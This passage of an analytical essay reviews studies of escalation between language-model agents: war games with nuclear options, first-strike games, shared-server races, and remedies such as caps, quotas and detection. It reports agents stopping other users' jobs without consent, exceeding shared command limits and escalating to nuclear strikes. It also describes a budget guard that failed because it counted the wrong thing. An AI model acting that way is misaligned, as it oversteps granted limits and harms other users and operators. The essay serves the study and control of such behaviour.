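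*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether models respond to toughness with toughness. Pairs of models acted out a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a sports jersey, with a refund, an apology and negative reviews at stake. The study compared 500 GPT-4o mini disputes, 250 Claude 3.7 Sonnet disputes and 250 Gemini 2.0 Flash disputes with 248 disputes between people. A language model labelled each statement as cooperative, competitive or neither. Competitive statements included threats and appeals to rules or fairness.

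Overall, people answered competitive moves in kind more often than the models did. Of the three models, GPT-4o mini responded to them most strongly, while Claude usually de-escalated. Among people and in each model, sellers were more likely than buyers to answer a competitive move with another, so k can differ between the two sides even when both run on the same model.

These rates have to be compared with how often an agent responds the same way to a friendly move. If an agent answers 60 per cent of threats with threats, but does the same with 60 per cent of proposals, its hostility doesn't depend on the other side's move and its k is zero. GPT-4o mini was also quick to turn competitive after non-competitive moves, so some of its strong response may be general hostility. Kwon and colleagues calculated both rates, and subtracting the rate after non-competitive moves from the rate after competitive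 ones would give a rough measure of reaction.

Even a large difference between the rates could have another cause, because both sides may get more competitive as a dispute drags on. A provocation test could show whether this is the case. The coding also needs care, since it would count two agents as competitive for politely quoting the refund policy to each other.

The evidence that toughness on one side predicts toughness on the other is weak and varies between models. A race may be more likely between successive versions of an agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that, in a large competition between agents with human-written instructions, dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. If people copied the winners' instructions, each generation of agents might be tougher than the last. But warmth was also crucial to success, which would work against this.

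### Eight nations that all built up

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim that language models fall into arms races. In the experiment, eight agents each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and all moves took effect at once. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries. The five models tested, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

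Some runs began just after an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no incident. For every model and starting situation, the agents' actions were more severe on average on the last day than on the first, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Military capacity rose in every case, even though the agents could have disarmed. Rivera and colleagues took this increase as a sign of "arms-race dynamics".

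Internal growth would also produce a rise in every case, including runs with no initial incident. The way the simulation measures military capacity makes this explanation more likely. A country gains one point for expanding its forces, holding an exercise or signing a defence agreement with a friendly country. Nothing wears out or needs upkeep, so the total falls only if a country disarms, gives weapons away or fights. In Richardson's terms, there is no damping, so steady building raises the total for as long as the game lasts.

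Scores for cybersecurity, political stability and "soft power", a measure of diplomatic standing, also tended to increase for all the models in all three situations. Many of the ordinary actions on the menu add a point to some score, so a rising score alone doesn't show that the countries were in a race.

The agents' stated reasons are mixed. One GPT-3.5 agent cited a rival's new nuclear weapons before expanding its own forces and launching a nuclear attack, which looks like a reaction. A Claude 2 agent expanded its forces as part of a plan to reduce tensions, saying only that this would enhance its country's capabilities. A GPT-4-Base agent also expanded its forces, and gave its reasoning as "blahblah blahblah blah".

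Rivera and colleagues also found that the general trends mostly held when they removed the agents' past actions, the countries' histories or their goals from the instructions. The agents could still have been reacting to events in these tests, because they received a daily summary of what had happened.

A test with scripted rivals would show how much of a country's military build-up is a response to its rivals' growth. A model would run one country, and scripts would run the other seven, keeping their military capacity flat in some runs and raising it by two points a day in others. If the model's country gained 1.0 point a day against flat rivals and 1.3 against growing ones, about three-quarters of its build-up in the second case would be internal rather than a response to the rivals' growth.

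Another test would take fewer resources. The agents learn about their rivals' forces from a daily report, so an experimenter could restart a saved game many times and change only the figures in that report. An analyst could also use the published data, without new runs, to compare countries from the same run with countries from different runs. Until someone does one of these tests, "build-up" is a better description of the result than "arms race".

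### Simulated nuclear crises

Later simulations used stronger models and let them bluff. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

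The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw only as descriptions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full-scale conventional assault scored 80 and a first nuclear strike 450. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, and twelve had one of 12 to 20 turns. These are the results, with wins counted only against other models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
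|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when there was a deadline. In one game, the side with more territory at the end would win outright, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It launched a limited nuclear strike, on the reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

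The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, whichever side hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another, defeat would destroy the losing side's political system. Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

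In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead in territory wins. Conceding therefore gives territory away, and the players can't agree on a settlement that benefits both. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would invite challenges from other countries. A game that rewarded compromise would be a more informative test of whether the models refuse to concede.

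Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Opponents de-escalated on the turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats, or 27 per cent. But the other 73 per cent includes cases where the opponent stayed at the same level, so it doesn't measure counter-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so the figure mostly describes how opponents responded to one unreliable threatener. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

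One comparison hints that GPT-5.2's reaction was weak, at least without a deadline, though it rests on very few games. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125, a warning that nuclear weapons are under consideration. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, Claude went as high as 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the other's homeland. GPT-5.2 never went above 250, a nuclear test, in any game of this scenario.

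The simulation's random accidents could support a much better test. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the resulting action but didn't know it was an accident. This works like a provocation test, because chance decides which moves are more provocative than intended. An analyst could compare how opponents responded after accidents and after the same choices without accidents. The chance of an accident depended on how dangerous the acting model had rated the situation, so the analyst should compare moves with the same rating.

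Eighteen of the 21 games had at least one accident. This sample is probably too small for a precise estimate, but the code is public and the models could play hundreds more games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident after choosing a lower step, and only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

### Games that end with the first attack

A much simpler game gives cleaner comparisons. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by staying peaceful while a rival attacked, and both preferred mutual peace to mutual attack. Any attack ended the game. The four models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and each played 20 games of each version:

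| Version | Games ending in war | Wars in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 |

In the basic version, wars came after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods. The agents struck first, before they had seen their rival do anything. The game can't show a build-up, because it has no level between peace and war, or retaliation, because agents can't respond to an attack.

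It does provide a good test of deadlines. Every version stopped after ten periods at most, but the agents knew this only in the third. In that version every game had a war, and most wars began at the start. Many agents reasoned that a rival would have nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, so they should attack in the period before, and so on back to the first. Sonnet changed the most, from no wars in the basic version to a war in every game.

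War was more common with three agents partly because there were more chances that at least one would attack. If each model's agents had attacked independently, at the rate implied by its two-agent games, about 71 per cent of the three-agent games would have ended in war. So about 6 percentage points of the 16-point rise would have occurred without any change in behaviour. Most of the rest came from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

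Chupilkin attributes the fall in wars with messages to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests another explanation. First-period wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them, and rivals' messages can't have caused that drop because agents couldn't read them until the second period. Perhaps the agents expected to be able to talk later, or perhaps the mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative. After the first period, there was only one war with messages and one without, so there were almost no later wars for the messages to prevent. A game that started with one round of messages and no attacks would be a fairer test of their effect.

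### From simulated crises to deployed agents

The main argument for taking these games seriously is that the players are the same kind of system that companies deploy. Rivera and colleagues point out that a real military or diplomatic agent would get its goals and background from written instructions, as the players do. Nuclear crises are also rare, and nobody can run one as an experiment, so simulation may be the only way to discover that a model becomes more aggressive near a deadline before it does so in a real crisis.

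To test whether models behave differently when they know that a scenario isn't real, Rivera and colleagues told some agents that the game was purely a simulation, with no effect on human lives. Average escalation did not change significantly, although GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent actions. This is mildly reassuring, but the result covers only three models from 2023, and newer models may be better at recognising a test without being told.

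A different objection is that models don't behave like people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used the jersey dispute to compare four models with people. The models expressed between 1.6 and 2.3 times as much anger as people did, and their anger generally varied less from one dispute to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from about half of its disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. These differences are a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for diplomats or customers, but they matter less for predicting how deployed agents will behave, because those agents are language models themselves.

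A more serious problem is that results don't carry over from one game to another. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4 was consistently aggressive, and GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. In Chupilkin's basic game, Sonnet never attacked, while 95 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war. The model versions may have differed, but the rules probably mattered more. Payne's players could gain territory by raising the pressure gradually, whereas Chupilkin's had to choose between peace and an attack that ended the game. Someone choosing the more peaceful model for a real negotiation would get opposite answers from the two studies.

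Results for one model may not hold for its successor either. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least, although both are OpenAI models. Payne sees more continuity, because the three companies' models showed similar "personalities" in an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where OpenAI's models were also highly cooperative. GPT-5's behaviour in Chupilkin's game makes it hard to rely on that continuity.

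The effects of changing the rules seem more likely to carry over to deployed agents than the rankings of models or the rates of war. Telling agents when the game would end led to war in every one of Chupilkin's games with all four models. In Payne's games, deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive but hardly changed Claude and Gemini. These results make deadlines worth testing in a real system. A figure such as "65 per cent of games end in war" is almost no help in predicting how a deployed agent will behave, because a small change in the rules can move it to 42.5 or 100 per cent.

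One way to learn how a particular agent will negotiate is to run a held-rival test on it with its usual instructions, tools and spending limits. If the agent buys parts, for example, a scripted supplier could refuse to lower its price in some sessions, concede steadily in others and threaten to walk away in the rest. If the agent makes the same offers in every session, its k is close to zero.

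## Damping the loop and checking that it worked

An operator with thousands of agents can't run a held-rival test on every pair, so a program has to scan the logs and flag pairs that seem to be racing. If races are rare, most of the flags will be false alarms, even if the program is accurate.

Suppose 1 interaction in 1,000 is a race, and the detector catches 95 per cent of races but also flags 2 per cent of other interactions. In 100,000 interactions there would be 100 races, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1,998 of the other 99,900 interactions. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, would be for actual races.

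Any automatic response would interrupt 21 harmless interactions for every race, so it has to be mild. It is worth using only if the benefit of interrupting a race is more than 21 times the harm of interrupting a harmless interaction. Slowing both agents for a minute might meet that condition, but removing their access to the server probably wouldn't. Reid and colleagues propose tiered responses, from rate limits up to pausing the whole system.

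At this error rate, having a person check every alarm would take 174 hours at five minutes each, or nearly two hours for each real race. A second test could discard most of the false alarms first. If it had the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 69 per cent of the alarms that reached a person would be real. A provocation test on a saved copy of the session would be better for this than a second program reading the same log, which would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

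People may also respond too late. With reaction coefficients of 1.2, a disturbance in the server pair grows about 400-fold in half an hour. A mild automatic limit could hold the agents at a tolerable level until someone works out whether they are really racing.

### Which term a remedy changes

A remedy can weaken the agents' reactions, strengthen their damping, shrink their grievances or impose a hard limit. The table applies each of these to the runaway server pair, which has reaction coefficients of 1.2, damping of 1 and grievance terms of 2:

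| Change | Loop gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | Runs away |
| Halve A's reaction to B | 0.72 | A settles at 11.4 requests a second, B at 15.7 |
| Raise both agents' damping to 1.5 | 0.64 | Both settle at 6.7 |
| Halve both grievance terms | 1.44 | Runs away, up to 3.5 minutes later |
| Cap both agents at 20 | 1.44 below the cap | Both climb to 20 and stay there |

An operator might weaken A's reaction by hiding B's activity from it, and strengthen damping by charging for each request. Giving the agents less work to submit would shrink their grievances, but here that would only delay the escalation. The cap limits the harm, but the agents start escalating again as soon as the operator lifts it. If their responses were curved, a temporary cap could move them to a lower balance point and might prevent this.

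The two Amazon sellers could have stopped their prices climbing by changing either multiplier. Bordeebook would have had to lower its multiplier from 1.270589 to below about 1.0017, or profnath would have had to undercut it by more than 21 per cent. A price cap of $200 would only have stopped the climb at $200, and the same two rules would have pushed any other book to the cap. A rule that added a fixed amount to a smaller multiple would have worked better. If bordeebook had charged 90 per cent of profnath's price plus $20, both prices would have settled at about $197.

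Reid and colleagues also propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect. This doesn't change the loop gain, but it can slow a race. If each agent in the runaway pair responds to what the other was doing five minutes ago, a disturbance doubles about every 23 minutes instead of every three and a half. That might give a person time to step in. But each agent must still know its own current rate. Otherwise, a delay of more than about a minute would destabilise even the stable server pair.

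### Calmer war games

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two ways to reduce escalation between language models. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, controlling every nation. They used only the scenario with no initial incident and ran each version ten times.

One intervention lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The other added a short passage to its instructions. One passage summarised research on escalation, and two others told each agent to write down some private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its goals against the risks or about ways to de-escalate. These were the average escalation scores:

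| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The de-escalation prompt also reduced the number of nuclear actions from about six across the ten original games to zero. These are large effects for such a simple change. But the nations still escalated as the game went on. Their score on the last day was 6.5, lower than the 11.1 under the original instructions but more than twice the average for the whole game.

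The results don't show which of Richardson's terms changed. The prompt may have made the agents react less to each other, which would lower the loop gain, or it may have made them choose milder actions regardless of what the others did. Lowering the temperature could work differently, by making a model even less likely to pick violent actions that were already unlikely.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and one peaceful starting scenario are too little evidence for that conclusion. They considered the model a hard test because it had little safety training, but a model that escalates a lot also has more room to improve. They didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it's unknown whether restraint made those goals harder to achieve. All eight nations also received the same treatment,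 so the results don't show how a restrained nation would fare against unrestrained ones.

### Batch auctions, pauses and trade

Changing the rules of a market can weaken an arms race without changing the traders. Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so a firm that is five millionths of a second faster than its rival gets the trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect all the orders that arrived within, say, a tenth of a second and process them together at a single price. The faster firm would benefit only if the batch closed in the five millionths of a second between the two orders, which would occur about once in 20,000 races, so firms would have little reason to buy a faster cable just because a rival had one.

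Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. On a £10,000 trade, the cost was a little over £3, and the races accounted for about 53p of it. The estimate is based on ordinary trading in 2015, not on a trial. It covers investors' savings, so it isn't direct evidence that firms would spend less on speed.

The evidence for trading pauses is weaker. Prices steadied after the five-second pause in May 2010, but that was a single case. A pause doesn't lower the loop gain unless something changes while it lasts, such as new buyers arriving or someone switching off a program.

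Richardson considered whether more cooperation, which he measured by trade, could offset an arms race. International trade fell sharply between 1929 and 1933. He estimated that stopping the arms race that followed would have required trade to grow two and a half times as fast as it had fallen. The estimate is rough because he assumed that the effect of trade was proportional to its growth. Rising trade between the rival alliances also did not prevent the First World War.

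His earlier budget figures suggest that an arms race is much easier to stop early. If his straight line for 1909–13 is right, the extra goodwill needed to halt the growth in arms spending roughly doubled every year.

### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

Agents that share a resource may waste it because nobody decides whose work comes first. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. The teams generally did worse, and which remedies helped depended on the task.

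In one task, between 4 and 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent.

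The leader may matter less than a stated order of priority. In another task, four agents competed for limited time to test and merge their code changes before a deadline. With a leader and a stated order of priority, the teams achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value, up from about 80 per cent. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

A leader was no help with group food orders and bookings. Here the usual problem was that one agent completed the order before reading a message about what another user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with different remedies and recorded how often the team then honoured the user's request:

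| Change in the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can complete the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read its messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Most of these failures came from poor coordination rather than an arms race, so the remedies may not work on hostile agents. In the computing task, only the Claude teams got a leader. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and Sonnet 5 agents did so only about once every two runs. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model did so about four to seven times per run, so a trial of leaders in those teams would be more informative about arms races.

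Letting agents talk to each other isn't a reliable remedy. In a task about booking clinic appointments, 69.5 per cent of bookings by Opus 5 teams succeeded when the agents could message each other and 81 per cent when they couldn't, though they could still share information through patient notes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams of agents behave as safely as single agents, but appointing a safety lead or publishing a safety specification did. Notes between agents helped bring about truces in Anthropic's server experiment, but in Chupilkin's games most of the decline in wars happened before the agents could read any messages.

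Telling agents how much of a shared resource they have used may not be enough either. In *Global Coherence* (2026), teams of GPT-6 Sol agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Showing them a running count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, but four out of five teams still exceeded the limit. Giving each agent its own quota kept teams within it. Quotas are a hard limit, so they would work even if the agents reacted to each other as strongly as before.

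### What damping can cost

When one agent holds back, its rival can benefit. If A in the stable server pair stops reacting to B, A's settled rate falls from 5 requests a second to 2, and B's falls from 5 to 3.2. The load on the server drops by almost half. But if the server hands out slots in proportion to requests, A's share falls from 50 to 38 per cent. Reid and colleagues argue that organisations whose agents hold back will quickly lose out to those whose agents don't, so the limits have to come from rules that bind everyone.

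A binding contract can make restraint safer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

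A mediator can also protect a player that wants to cooperate. Each player may let the mediator choose its move. The mediator cooperates if both players do this and defects if only one does, so nobody can exploit a player that relies on it.

All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single games without such arrangements. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play helped much less if the models kept changing partners. Cooperation under these arrangements increased when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. This is encouraging because it suggests that competition need not drive out restraint. But the payoffs were known and the game enforced every contract automatically, which is harder to arrange between companies.

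Each side also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. They point out that AI systems have no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Checking is easier when two agents share a server, because the server can count their requests. It can't measure what an agent is able to do but hasn't done yet, so limits on request rates are easier to verify than limits on capability.

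If the sides disagree about whether someone broke the rules, an outside arbitrator can decide. Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators and agreeing on standards of evidence in advance, and allowing a period in which either side can cancel a large commitment. They acknowledge that this works only at human speed, so the agents would still need an automatic limit while they wait for a decision.

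Mutual commitments are a poor remedy for a price war, because they would create a cartel. Prices can also rise without any agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. The marketplace operator, rather than the sellers, should therefore set any limits on repricing, and check afterwards whether the gap between prices and costs has widened.

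Pauses can cause a rush to act before they begin. Suppose trading stops whenever a price falls by 7 per cent. A trader who fears being unable to sell during the pause has a reason to sell at 6 per cent, and that sale brings the pause closer. Language models might rush too, given how they reacted to a known ending in Chupilkin's games.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for a pause secret so that agents can't exploit them. Agents that are paused often enough might still learn roughly what sets off a pause, so an operator could vary the trigger. To check whether agents rush to act before a pause, the operator could announce the trigger in half of the test runs and compare how active the agents are just before they reach it in each half.

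### Checking a remedy

An operator can check a remedy in five steps:

1. Choose the measure of the race, the time step and the size of improvement that would count as success before collecting any data.
2. Run held-rival tests on both agents to measure the loop gain before the change.
3. Assign new sessions to two groups at random, and apply the remedy to only one of them.
4. Repeat the held-rival tests in both groups, and compare how much the loop gain has changed in each.
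5. Run the agents against each other live in both groups, and measure the total harm.

The control group matters because many races subside without help, and alarms tend to go off when things are at their worst, so an improvement after an intervention may not be due to it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 47.4 per cent of cases with a leader in charge of the order and in 45.5 per cent with nothing changed. Adding a leader therefore seems to have made little difference.

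Small tests will often be inconclusive. Suppose a remedy lowers one agent's settled response from 1.2 to 0.8 and leaves the other's at 0.9, which reduces the loop gain from 1.08 to 0.72. With 20 runs per agent in each group and the same variation between runs as before, the difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement would require about 100 runs per agent in each group.

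A cap needs a different check because it doesn't lower the loop gain while the agents are below the limit. The operator should confirm that the agents stay within the cap, then lift it in some copies of the session. If the agents in those copies start escalating again, the cap has to stay.

The race may also move to a variable that the remedy doesn't cover. If the operator limits how often each copy of an agent can send requests, the agent could start more copies, put more work into each request or try to revoke its rival's access. The operator should list such alternatives in advance and record their use in both groups.

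Sometimes a remedy covers the wrong variable from the start. In an earlier part of the study that tested quotas, *Global Coherence* describes a guard meant to enforce the shared budget. It made no difference in 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of commands, and the teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A total across every route, such as the server's whole workload or the minutes of work each agent lost, would make this kind of failure easier to notice.
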